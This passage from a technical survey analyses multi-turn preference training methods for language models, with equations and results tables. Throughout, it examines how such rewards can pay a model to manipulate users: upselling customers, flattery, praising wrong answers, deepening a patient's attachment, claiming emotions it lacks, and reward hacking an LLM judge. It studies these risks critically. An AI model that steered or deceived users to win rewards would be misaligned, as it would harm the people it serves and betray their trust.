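Shani and colleagues built a teaching environment, Education Dialogue, to test the method where no natural reward exists. They had Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, write conversations in which a teacher gives a student a lesson on a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. Each student likes a particular way of learning and may become anxious, rude or disengaged when the teacher uses another. Teachers have preferences too, and some blame the student when the lesson goes badly. The researchers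 then trained two much smaller T5 models on these conversations, one to play the teacher, which is the policy, and one to play the student, which is the user simulator.

Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences, by reading pairs of lessons between the T5 teacher and student and picking the better one. Its choices became the training data for the preference model and the reward model. Its instructions describe a good interaction by qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic": the teacher explains things clearly and enthusiastically and invites questions and participation, and the student is comfortable enough to seek clarification, contribute ideas and disagree respectfully.

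The single-turn baseline got some help with looking ahead. Gemini saw the lesson so far with two possible replies and had to choose the one that would lead to a better interaction, on the same criteria. After training, Gemini compared 1,000 lessons from each method with lessons from the others. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that MTPO-τ won:

| Opponent | T5-Large (770 million parameters) | T5-XL (3 billion parameters) |
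|---|---|---|
| Teacher trained only by imitation | 91.4 | 95.9 |
| Single-turn RLHF | 72.3 | 95.1 |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 71.2 | 86.1 |

Sampling error is between 0.5 and 1.5 points, so chance can't explain these margins. With T5-Large, however, feedback on whole conversations did little by itself. Multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF in only 54.8% of comparisons, and most of MTPO-τ's lead came from replacing the fixed reward with a preference model and self-play. Whole-conversation feedback made a large difference with T5-XL, where multi-turn RLHF won 82.0% of comparisons.

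The size of the lead also depends on the judge. Shani and colleagues ran a wider set of comparisons with Flan-T5 XL, a smaller model whose judgements they had found to correlate with Gemini's. With this judge, MTPO-τ won 58.8% of comparisons against multi-turn RLHF and 64.6% against single-turn RLHF. The experiment can't separate two possible explanations for the smaller lead. Flan-T5 may be a noisier judge, which would push every result towards 50%, or MTPO-τ may have learned Gemini's particular preferences, since Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the results in the table.

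The wider comparison included a second single-turn baseline, in which the researchers continued the conversation after each of the two replies and had the judge compare the completed lessons. This is closer to what MTPO does, but with RLHF it was no better than asking the judge to predict, winning 48.5% of comparisons between the two. Shani and colleagues suggest that such estimates become biased as the policy changes, because they reflect how an earlier version of the teacher would have continued the conversation.

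No people took part in the training or evaluation. Shani and colleagues defend this by saying that the goal in this environment is to match Gemini's preferences, for which human ratings would only be a proxy. That is reasonable for testing an optimiser, but the experiment does not show whether real students would prefer these lessons or learn more from them.

### Car Dealer

The other environment, Car Dealer, has an exact measure of success. It comes from *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), a collection of tasks for testing reinforcement learning on language models. A seller negotiates with a simulated buyer, and the task stands in for real interactions such as persuading someone to buy a car. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a seller who mentions a compelling feature of the product and closes the deal several turns later. This delay makes credit assignment hard.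 The seller may also have to infer parts of the buyer's state, such as impatience.

Shani and colleagues trained a T5-Large dealer and a T5-Large customer on the published conversations. When a sale takes place, a Flan-T5 model reads the price from the transcript, and that price is the reward. For methods that need comparisons, they fed the two prices into the Bradley–Terry formula to get the probability that one conversation beats the other. The average rewards over five training runs were:

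| Source of feedback during training | Reward-based method | MTPO |
|---|---|---|
| The actual prices, or comparisons based on them | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| A model learned from preference data | 53.2 | 58.6 |

The reward-based method is ordinary reinforcement learning on the price in the first row and multi-turn RLHF in the second. Each figure has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.2 or ±0.3. MTPO came within about a point of the method trained on the prices, even though its comparisons indicated only which sale was better, not by how much.

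The gap in the second row is more surprising, because the preferences here did follow the Bradley–Terry model, as the RLHF reward model assumes, and RLHF still did worse. Shani and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better, perhaps because it depends less on which policy produced the conversations. However, MTPO also did better with the learned preference model than with exact comparisons, which is odd if the learned model is only an approximation of them. Differences of a point or two may therefore reflect details of the training setup more than the merits of each kind of feedback.

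### A preference at every turn

Wu and colleagues took the game in another direction with Optimistic Multi-step Preference Optimization (OMPO), whose journal version dates from 2026. MTPO asks for a preference once, at the end. OMPO's game has a preference at every turn, and each player tries to win as many turns as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{h=1}^{H} P\big([s_h, y_h] \succ [s'_h, y'_h]\big)\right]$$

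Here $[s_h, y_h]$ is one player's conversation up to and including its reply at turn $h$, and $[s'_h, y'_h]$ is the other's. Wu and colleagues argue that feedback at each turn helps a model learn which steps were right. For example, a chain of mathematical reasoning can contain a wrong step and still reach the correct answer, and comparing only final answers wouldn't reveal the error.

"Optimistic" refers to the update, which uses twice the current payoff minus the previous one, on the assumption that the payoff will keep changing in the same direction. This is useful against an opponent that is also changing. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to come within a margin $\epsilon$ of equilibrium grows as $1/\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for earlier methods, including, by their account, MTPO. Cutting the margin to a tenth then takes ten times as many updates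 instead of a hundred. In small artificial grid worlds, where they could calculate everything exactly, OMPO got very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while a version without the optimistic step needed 2,000.

For conversation, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on MT-Bench-101, a set of multi-turn dialogues that test skills such as remembering earlier details and correcting mistakes. A small preference model called PairRM supplied the comparisons, and GPT-4o mini rated each turn from 1 to 10. The average rating rose from 6.22 before training to 6.78 after three rounds of OMPO. DPO on pairs of whole conversations reached 6.36 after one round but fell to 5.39 by the third.

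These results seem to contradict Shani and colleagues, who warn that comparing individual turns can create "destructive biases". Wu and colleagues tested this directly with MPO, their method without the optimistic step. After one round, it scored 6.63 with a preference for each turn and 6.46 with a preference for the finished conversation. They attribute this to neighbouring questions in the benchmark, which are often largely unrelated, so the later turns add noise to the judgement of an early reply. On two sets of mathematics problems, the choice made almost no difference. Feedback on the whole conversation is most useful when an early reply affects what happens later, as it does in a lesson or a negotiation.

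In practice, OMPO's training is also more short-sighted than its theory. The theoretical Q-value adds up the preferences at all later turns, but in the conversation experiments Wu and colleagues estimated it from the preference at the current turn alone to save computation. They report that using the rest of the conversation helped slightly in the first two rounds and made little difference by the end.

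### Which changes in the user the reward pays for

The four questions about a training method get different answers in the three conversation experiments:

| | Education Dialogue | Car Dealer | OMPO on MT-Bench-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user's messages respond? | Yes, a T5 student answers | Yes, a T5 customer answers | No, the questions come from the benchmark |
| Who scores the conversation? | A preference model trained on Gemini's choices | A model that reads the price, or a preference model trained on price comparisons | PairRM |
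| Is the goal fixed beforehand? | The topic is, but the score concerns how the lesson goes | Yes, and it is the seller's goal | The score reflects general quality |
| How far ahead does the reward look? | To the end of the lesson | To the end of the negotiation | To the current reply |

In Education Dialogue, the user state is one of the judging criteria. Gemini judges a lesson partly by whether the student feels comfortable, which it can only tell from what the student writes. The teacher can meet this criterion by switching to the student's favourite way of learning, which is presumably what Shani and colleagues had in mind, but it could also avoid the difficult parts of the topic or praise wrong answers until the student sounds confident. Understanding is not among the listed criteria, though it may still affect Gemini's choice, since the phrase "other than" can mean "as well as". When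 Gemini wrote the original lessons, it also had to estimate the probability that the student had understood, but the instructions for comparing lessons do not use this estimate.

The published examples show that a student can seem satisfied without understanding. In one, a student asks how to know which element has a given number of protons. The teacher replies, in effect, that the periodic table tells us, and the student says they get it now and thanks the teacher. Shani and colleagues use this lesson as an example of a preferred conversation, compared with one in which the teacher blames the student for not understanding. In another example, the teacher mistakenly names "Ottoman Russia" as one of the Central Powers in the First World War, and the student still ends by saying they understand. These lessons illustrate the environment and are not evidence of what MTPO taught the model. But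 they show that a student's thanks would be a poor measure of learning here, and the experiments include no better one.

Car Dealer directly rewards the dealer for getting the customer to pay more. Suppose a customer is ready to pay 50 and the dealer talks them into wanting extras that bring the price to 60. The extra 10 is a clear example of a user-state incentive. But a dealer can also get a higher price without changing what the customer wants, by working out what they would have paid anyway or by holding back a discount. Shani and colleagues report only the price, so the advantage of MTPO over multi-turn RLHF shows that it found better ways to sell, but not whether those involved changing what customers want. The same question arises in work on negotiation that uses logs of past conversations instead of a live simulator.

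Neither of MTPO's safeguards against drifting too far, the KL penalty and self-play, directly limits influence on the user. The KL penalty compares the probabilities of whole conversations under two policies, including the probabilities of the user's responses. The user response model is the same in both cases, so its factors cancel, leaving only the probabilities of the assistant's words. A reply that talks the user into something is therefore penalized no more than an equally unusual reply that leaves the user unchanged. In self-play, if influencing the user wins comparisons, both copies of the policy learn to do it and each still wins half the time, while a copy that stopped would win less often.

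In OMPO's experiment, by contrast, the policy gains nothing from changing what the user says next, because the user's questions are fixed and the estimated Q-value includes nothing after the current reply. Training the full version of the objective with a responsive user would bring back an incentive to influence the user, since each reply would then get credit for making later turns easier to win.

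Shani and colleagues do not discuss this side of the method. In their introduction, they describe planning ahead to steer a conversation towards one's purpose as part of what makes human dialogue powerful. The limitations they list are the small T5 models and the environments built from prompts. In the conference's checklist, they mark the question about positive and negative societal impacts as not applicable, explaining that the work is foundational research on generic algorithms. Wu and colleagues name the fixed length of their conversations as a limitation and expect their work to make models more trustworthy. Abdulhai and colleagues warn that simulated speakers may behave very differently from people, and say that they designed the tasks to compare algorithms, not to measure how well a model deals with humans.

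## Learning from paired conversations without a separate value model

MTPO trains a value model alongside the policy, which requires keeping a second large network in memory. REFUEL, from Gao and colleagues, needs no value model because it runs two conversations to the end from the same point and compares their rewards. Other researchers use a simpler method, applying a DPO-style loss to pairs of whole conversations. But the algebra behind DPO is not exact when the other party responds unpredictably, as users do.

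### REFUEL: two endings from the same point

To make one training example, the current policy $\pi_t$ talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn $h$. It then generates two replies, $y_h$ and $y'_h$, to the same transcript $s_h$, and both conversations continue to the end. A reward model scores the two finished transcripts, $\tau$ and $\tau'$.

The derivation starts from the ideal update, which raises the Q-value as far as possible while paying a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. This problem has an exact solution of the same kind as the one behind DPO:

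$$\pi_{t+1}(y_h \mid s_h) = \frac{\pi_t(y_h \mid s_h)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, Q^{\pi_t}(s_h, y_h)\big)}{Z(s_h)}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the normalising term $Z(s_h)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(s_h)$ directly, because that would mean adding up over every possible reply. But it depends only on the transcript so far, and both replies answer the same transcript. Solving for the Q-value gives $\frac{1}{\eta}\big(\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}}{\pi_t} + \log Z(s_h)\big)$ for each reply, so subtracting one from the other removes $\log Z(s_h)$:

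$$Q^{\pi_t}(s_h, y_h) - Q^{\pi_t}(s_h, y'_h) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y_h \mid s_h)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y'_h \mid s_h)}\right)$$

The Q-values are unknown too, but the final reward of a rollout is an unbiased estimate of one: individual rollouts come out too high or too low, and the average is right. REFUEL therefore chooses the new policy by least squares, fitting the difference in log-probability ratios to the difference in final rewards:

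$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y_h \mid s_h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y'_h \mid s_h)}\right) - \big(r(\tau) - r(\tau')\big)\right)^2\right]$$

To see one update in the football example, suppose the assistant names the American football champions 80% of the time and asks which sport the user means 20% of the time. With the same scores as before but no discounting, asking always leads to a final reward of 3, while answering directly leads to 3 with half of the users and 0 with the rest. The difference between the two final rewards is 0 in half of the pairs and 3 in the other half. The least-squares fit is the average, 1.5, which is the true difference in Q-values. With $\eta = 0.5$, the difference in log ratios should be 0.75, so the odds of asking grow by a factor of $e^{0.75} \approx 2.1$, from 0.25 to 0.53. The assistant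 now asks 35% of the time, and a second update of the same size would raise that to 53%.

Talking soccer fans into caring about the American result would have the same advantage of 1.5 over the direct answer, and the update would strengthen it by the same factor.

The step size $\eta$ can be large. In their main test, Gao and colleagues set it to 100 for the first iteration and 10 for the second. They did not rescale the reward model's scores, so the effect of $\eta$ depends on how widely those scores vary. At $\eta = 100$, a score gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 2.7. The KL penalty measures distance from the current policy, not the original model, so it limits each update, but the total drift can still grow with every iteration.

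Gao and colleagues prove that if the least-squares fit is accurate, REFUEL eventually produces a policy about as good as any policy whose conversations the training data covers. Fitting differences makes an accurate fit easier to achieve, since the model doesn't have to learn how promising each transcript is in absolute terms. The guarantee doesn't extend to the best possible policy, because the method doesn't deliberately explore unfamiliar replies.

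### The test with a simulated user

The main test was part of the same experiment that compared DPO on stored and self-generated histories. GPT-4 again judged each model against the original Llama 3 8B. The opening prompts came from UltraInteract, a dataset of mostly complex reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user, and a published reward model, ArmoRM, scored the finished conversations during training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won. REBEL is a single-reply method with the same least-squares loss.

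| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |
| REBEL, last reply only, own conversations | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, any reply, histories from the dataset | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, one iteration | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
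| REFUEL, two iterations | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that their 8B model beats the 70B model in long conversations. The two models were each compared with the original 8B model, never with each other. At turn five, their 8B model has a win rate of 59.4% after one iteration, against 55.4% for the 70B model. With 500 test conversations, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about three points, so this gap alone could be due to chance. Averaged over all turns, the 70B model is well ahead, at 61.2% against 56.3%.

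The trend across turns is stronger evidence. The 70B model's win rate falls by 15 points between the first turn and the fifth, while REFUEL's rises by almost five. Comparison with the two REBEL variants suggests that REFUEL improves because it combines on-policy histories with training at every turn. One variant has on-policy histories but trains only the last reply, and the other trains any reply but takes its histories from a dataset. REFUEL's average is about two points higher than either variant's. In Gao and colleagues' example conversations, the baseline models restart their calculations at each turn, while the REFUEL model builds on its earlier results.

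Part of the gain may come from learning to suit this particular simulated user, which was told only to pretend to be the user and say what question they would ask next. It had no goal to reach or abandon and gave no rating, so the policy had little to gain from making it feel satisfied. The policy could still benefit from steering the user towards questions that it answers well, for instance by ending each reply with an inviting suggestion. GPT-4 compared whole dialogues, each with its own follow-up questions, so the win rates can't separate better answers from easier questions. The REFUEL paper's conclusion, which also covers limitations, does not mention influence on users.

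### Fixing the user's questions in advance

In a second test, Gao and colleagues took the user's messages from stored conversations instead of simulating a user, as if the person had written down a list of questions beforehand. They replaced the user response model $T(x_{h+1} \mid s_h, y_h)$ with $T(x_{h+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_h)$, which depends only on the user's own earlier messages. The assistant still wrote every reply, and each one had to follow from its earlier replies.

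As in OMPO's experiment, this prevents a reply from affecting the reward through the user's later messages. The policy can still write replies that score highly under the reward model without being good, and it can still use earlier replies to set up its later ones.

REFUEL kept its lead in this setting. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's whole conversation to that of the original 8B model, on UltraInteract and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset:

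| Method | Anthropic data | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL, last reply only, histories from the dataset | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| REBEL, last reply only, own earlier replies | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| REBEL, any reply, histories from the dataset | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| REFUEL | 82.8 | 79.6 |

On UltraInteract, REFUEL's six-point lead over the next best method is more than twice its standard error. Its lead on the Anthropic data is too small to distinguish from chance. At least some of the benefit of multi-turn training can therefore come from better coordination between the assistant's own replies, without any influence on the user. The two tests used different reward models and training settings, so it is unknown how much of the gain in the main test came from this coordination.

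The drawback is that the user can't respond to what the assistant says. In one dialogue that Gao and colleagues print from the Anthropic data, the user begins by asking for pranks to play on a schoolmate, and two versions of the assistant refuse in different words. The user's next message in both versions is "i guess a specific one", which reads like the answer to a question neither assistant asked.

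Fixing the user's questions in advance penalizes clarifying questions most. In the football example, a user with a fixed list of questions would never say which sport they meant. If the assistant asks and the conversation ends without an answer, it scores 0, compared with an average of 1.5 for answering directly. The same update that raised the share of clarifying questions from 20% to 35% would now lower it to 11%. Fixed questions remove the reward for finding out what the user wants as well as the reward for changing it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the setup has limitations, but they see an advantage in having questions that come from people instead of a language model.

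### Why the normalising term survives in whole conversations

REFUEL adjusts only the reply at which two conversations part. It would be more economical to take two complete conversations, label one as the winner, and adjust every reply in both. The obvious way is to add up DPO's log ratios over the turns:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{h}\log\frac{\pi(y_h^w \mid s_h^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h^w \mid s_h^w)} - \beta\sum_{h}\log\frac{\pi(y_h^l \mid s_h^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h^l \mid s_h^l)}\right)\right]$$

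In the single-reply version from Rafailov and colleagues, the normalising term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels because both answers share the prompt $x$. A conversation has one such term for each turn. Two conversations with the same opening share the first term, but once the agent's replies or the user's responses differ, the conversations pass through different states and the later terms no longer match.

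Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out exactly what is left over. Let $V(s)$ be the best expected reward from state $s$ onward, after subtracting the KL penalty. The reward of a conversation is then

$$r(\tau) = \beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)} + V(s_1) + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big(V(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h, y_h\big]\Big)$$

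The loss uses the first sum, and $V(s_1)$ cancels between two conversations with the same opening. The last sum measures luck. Each term compares how promising the conversation is after the user's actual message with how promising it was on average before that message.

Suppose the assistant gives two users the same direct answer about American football. One user likes it and that conversation scores 3, while the other doesn't and that conversation scores 0. The expected score was 1.5, so luck added 1.5 to one score and subtracted 1.5 from the other, which accounts for the whole difference. If the loss has no term for luck, training treats the difference as the result of the assistant's replies. It makes whatever the assistant wrote to the happy user more likely and whatever it wrote to the disappointed user less likely, even if that was a well-judged apology.

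The luck term is zero when the same action always produces the same response. This is true of most of the tasks Xiong and colleagues studied, in which a model solves mathematics problems by writing Python code and reading the output. They state that their multi-turn DPO loss (the formula above) is valid only in such deterministic settings and is biased when a person or another language model supplies the response. The possible error grows as those responses vary more. They suggest training a value network to estimate the luck term, but that would bring back the component these methods were meant to remove. REFUEL avoids the problem because it compares expected rewards at one shared state and averages over what users do next.

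A transcript also contains text that the policy didn't write, such as program output or a user's messages. Some earlier methods treated the whole transcript as one long answer by the model. But the probabilities of outside messages cancel from the ratio, as they do in MTPO's KL penalty, so Xiong and colleagues mask those tokens, excluding them from the loss so that training adjusts only the probabilities of the model's own words.

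Masking the user's messages doesn't remove the incentive to influence the user. If a winning conversation contains the message "You've convinced me", training doesn't change the probability of those words, but it raises the probability of the assistant's reply that prompted them. The labeller may also have chosen the conversation because of the user's message.

Xiong and colleagues also derive a version for unpaired data, based on a method called KTO. Each conversation is labeled desirable or undesirable. Training raises the summed log ratio of the desirable ones relative to a baseline and lowers that of the undesirable ones. This is convenient when people rate single conversations instead of comparing two, but it also assumes deterministic responses.

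In the experiments, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. Training raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 84.1% to 86.3% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 51.0% to 54.5% on the harder MATH benchmark. The model interacted with a Python interpreter, which has no beliefs or wishes to change, so the results can't show whether this training leads a model to influence users.

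### Occupancy measures and conversations of equal length

Direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO), from Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, tries to make the normalising term the same everywhere. It replaces the usual KL penalty on reply probabilities with a penalty on the occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy reaches each combination of state and reply, with later turns counting for less:

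$$d^{\pi}(s,y) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{T}}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t = s,\; y_t = y \mid \pi)$$

Here $T$ is the number of turns, counted from $t = 0$. The best occupancy measure is $d_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$. Because it is a single distribution over all state-action pairs, $Z$ is the same for every state. Two conversations therefore have the same normalising term at each turn, even if they pass through different states.

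Their lengths remain a problem. Without discounting, a five-turn conversation contributes $\log Z$ five times and a three-turn conversation three times, so the difference contains $2\log Z$. Shi and colleagues divide each conversation's total by its discounted length, after which both contribute $\log Z$ exactly once and it cancels. The user's response probabilities cancel too. The result is the summed DPO loss with each log ratio multiplied by a weight:

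$$\phi(t,T) = \gamma^{t}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

In a five-turn conversation with $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. Early replies count for more because they are part of every later state. A first reply that wins over the user gets about six times the weight of the last reply. When $\gamma$ is zero, only the first reply counts and the loss becomes ordinary DPO.

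Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue in *SDPO* that this derivation applies the discount factor twice, once in the occupancy measure and again when adding up the rewards, and that it doesn't prove that dividing by length is legitimate. Shi and colleagues themselves acknowledge a more basic difficulty. A policy can't choose its occupancy measure freely, because each new state contains the previous one plus a response from the environment. They conclude that no loss of this kind can rigorously optimise the objective in general, and they present DMPO as a good approximation.

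The DMPO experiments used a simulated shopping site and two text-based worlds, one for school science experiments and one for household tasks. With Llama-2-7B and carefully filtered training pairs, DMPO and the unweighted loss nearly tied on the shopping site, scoring 0.701 and 0.698. The gap was larger on familiar kinds of science task, at 0.724 against 0.685. In a separate comparison with deliberately noisy losing examples, DMPO did better than DPO on eight of ten tests. None of these environments includes a real or simulated user. The paper's ethics statement says the method raises no additional ethical dilemmas, but it warns that language models may perpetuate biases and recommends risk assessments before deployment.

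SDPO, the alternative from Ma and colleagues, makes the two sides equal in length by training on short segments. GPT-4o finds a turn in a poor conversation where the agent could have done better, and the agent replays the conversation five times from just before that turn. GPT-4o then selects the part that made the best replay better than the original, and SDPO pairs it with an equally long part of the original. When Ma and colleagues made the losing segment longer than the winning one in one test, training collapsed and the model could no longer hold a conversation. Equal lengths make $Z$ cancel without any division, but the result still assumes that a policy can reach the ideal occupancy measure.

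They ran their experiments in Sotopia, a set of role-played social situations in which each party has a private goal. Agents trained with SDPO averaged 8.56 out of 10 for reaching their goals when talking to copies of themselves, compared with 8.28 for DMPO and 7.95 for DPO on single replies. Ma and colleagues note that one conversation may score higher than another because the other party behaved differently, and they treat this as noise that makes it harder to learn the right behaviour. Replaying the conversation from a late turn reduces this noise. But some differences in the other party's behaviour are responses to what the agent wrote, and an agent in a negotiation is often trying to change that behaviour.

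Ma and colleagues consider whether their agents might be reaching their goals by threats or deception. They conclude that they are not, because scores for the relationship between the two parties rose together with the goal scores. That is reasonable evidence against open threats but weaker evidence against deception, since an undiscovered lie need not harm the relationship.

### Whoever picks the winner sets the incentive

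A DPO-style loss takes two transcripts and a label, and trains the policy as if the labeller's choices revealed the reward. It has no reward function of its own. Suppose a labeller compares pairs of equally accurate replies, one flattering and one plain, and prefers the flattering reply 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these odds of 1.5 imply a small reward gap of 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Ma and colleagues used, a policy that fitted this preference exactly would multiply the odds of flattery by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Real training stops well short of an exact fit, but the labels alone determine whether it pushes the policy towards flattery or away from it.

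Using stored conversations does not prevent this, because the users in them were responding to the assistant. If the assistant talked a user into something and the labeller liked how the conversation ended, training rewards the persuasion. Shi and colleagues always labelled an expert's attempt as the winner, which rewards the model for doing whatever the expert did. That is harmless for a shopping task, but if the expert were a skilled salesperson, the model would learn to sell.

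A label can also depend on a fact that the model can't change by persuading the user. In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) use such labels to train a model to decide whether to answer or ask a clarifying question. Their method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), starts from conversations with known correct answers. In each starting pair, the winning reply comes from the dataset, and a larger model writes the losing reply. If the winning reply asks a question, the losing reply answers directly, and vice versa.

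During training, the model also writes its own reply. If it answers where the dataset has a question, or asks where the dataset has an answer, its reply becomes the new loser. If its choice matches the dataset, a simulated user responds to any questions until the model gives an answer. A program then compares that answer with the correct one. The whole continuation becomes the new winner if the two match well and the new loser if they don't. The model then trains with the ordinary DPO loss.

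In one of their examples, a user asks for a company's total liabilities without naming a year. A model trained only by imitation guessed 2019. The ACT model asked which year, learned it was 2018, and gave the right figure. The correct answer was fixed beforehand, so the model would have gained nothing by persuading the user to accept the 2019 figure instead.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. These results are for Zephyr 7B trained on 50 conversations about financial tables. The first column measures the choice between asking and answering, and the second the quality of answers given after a clarifying question:

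| Training | Choice of action (F1) | Answers after a question (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| Starting pairs only | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| With the model's own replies, no simulated continuation | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full method | 82.2 | 57.2 |

The simulated continuation barely changes whether the model asks a question, but it adds seven points to the score for how the model uses the response. The results were less consistent on a reading-comprehension task, where simpler methods sometimes chose the right action more often. Chen and colleagues say their biggest limitation is relying on labels. They assume the dataset is right about when a question is needed and what the correct answer is, and noisy labels could teach a model to ask unnecessary questions. Their ethics discussion covers misuse, false answers and safety filters, but not whether training might reward influencing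 the user.

*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) trains a model for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people work through mixed feelings about changing a habit. GPT-3.5 plays 96 patients who smoke or are obese and who differ in age, history and willingness to cooperate. At each turn, the therapist model writes several possible replies, and the conversation continues for a few messages after each one. Counselling has no correct answer to check against, so GPT-3.5 also acts as the judge and scores the results. The best and worst replies form a pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1, and the conversation carries on from the best. After many conversations, the model trains on the pairs with DPO, and the cycle repeats seven times. CollabLLM, which also scores replies by simulating what follows, can likewise use DPO for the training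 step. Because the two replies in each pair follow the same transcript, the normalising term cancels as it does in the single-turn case.

Baruch and colleagues compared looking ahead by five messages with not looking ahead. Without look-ahead, the judge scores the conversation right after the therapist's reply, before the patient can react. Three of the five look-ahead messages come from the patient, so with look-ahead a reply gets credit for how the patient responds. The comparison therefore also shows what happens when the patient's reaction becomes part of the reward.

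The average score was 3.45 before training. Looking ahead gave a higher score in each of the seven rounds and reached 3.98 in the last. Without it, the score peaked at 3.78 in the fourth round and fell to 3.57 by the end. When Baruch and colleagues compared the best model of each kind, the overall difference was not statistically significant, but the difference in the therapist–patient relationship just reached significance.

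The relationship score comes from two questionnaires that GPT-3.5, as the judge, filled in from the patient's point of view. One covers satisfaction, motivation and learning. The other has 17 statements about the therapist, such as "The therapist made me feel close to it" and "The therapist shared its feelings with me." No item measures whether the patient smoked less or made a plan to. Feeling understood may well help a person change, and motivational interviewing depends on trust, but the score would reward closeness just as much if it made the patient more attached to the chatbot and no nearer to quitting. A model can also raise the score by claiming emotions it may not have.

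Baruch and colleagues recognise part of this risk. They warn that the judge may give higher scores for superficial features typical of language models, which they call a type of reward hacking. They do not think that using the same model as patient and judge is the main source of the danger, since both stay fixed during training, and they report a moderate correlation between the judge's scores and human assessments. Their warning concerns inaccurate judging, but the therapist could still influence an accurate judge's scores, because the questionnaire measures how the patient feels about the therapist and the therapist can influence that feeling directly.

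Each score in this method also depends on a single simulated continuation, so a reply may win because the patient happened to be cooperative. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) makes luck matter less by sampling several client responses after each coach reply. It also trains the client model alongside the coach, so the coach can't rely on the weaknesses of one unchanging simulated user.

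## Scoring a reply by simulating the conversation that follows

Preference Tree Optimization scored a reply using one simulated continuation, and the score depended partly on how the patient felt about the therapist. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) also looks a few messages ahead, but it averages several continuations and checks the result against an answer fixed before the conversation begins. (These are not the Wu and colleagues who developed OMPO.) Because the answer is fixed, the assistant loses most of what it could gain by changing what the user wants. But the score also includes a model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, and a high rating can make up for a worse result on the task.

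### From a candidate reply to a reward

A series of good replies may not produce a good result. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an engaging article. An assistant trained on single replies may write a decent introduction and a decent conclusion that don't fit together. It might do better to ask the user whether the conclusion should keep the tone of the introduction.

CollabLLM scores a reply by trying it out on a user simulator with a hidden goal, such as a particular article or a problem to solve. The assistant writes a candidate reply, and the two models continue the conversation from there several times, for a few turns each time. The training program scores every resulting conversation and averages the scores. This average is the multiturn-aware reward (MR):

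$$\mathrm{MR}(y_h \mid s_h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P(\cdot \mid s_h, y_h)}\big[R^*(s_h, y_h, c \mid g)\big]$$

Here $s_h$ is the transcript so far, $y_h$ the candidate reply, $g$ the user's goal and $c$ a continuation of at most $w$ turns. Wu and colleagues set $w$ to 2 and ran three continuations per reply, so scoring one reply takes up to six further exchanges. If every continuation ran to the end of the conversation, the MR would be a Q-value. As it is, a reply gets no credit for anything that happens after the two simulated turns.

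The score of a conversation $t$ has three terms:

$$R^*(t \mid g) \simeq S\big(\mathrm{Extract}(t),\, a_g\big) \;-\; \min\big[\lambda N(t),\, 1\big] \;+\; R_{\text{LLM}}(t)$$

The first term is the task score, which a program computes by extracting the latest solution from the conversation and comparing it with the reference answer $a_g$. The second is a penalty for length, where $N(t)$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user reads and writes. In coding and mathematics, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so the penalty is 0.5 at 1,000 tokens and reaches its cap of 1 at 2,000. For documents, which vary more in length, $\lambda$ is 0.0001 and the penalty reaches its cap at 10,000 tokens. The last term is a judge model's rating of interactivity, from 0 to 1.

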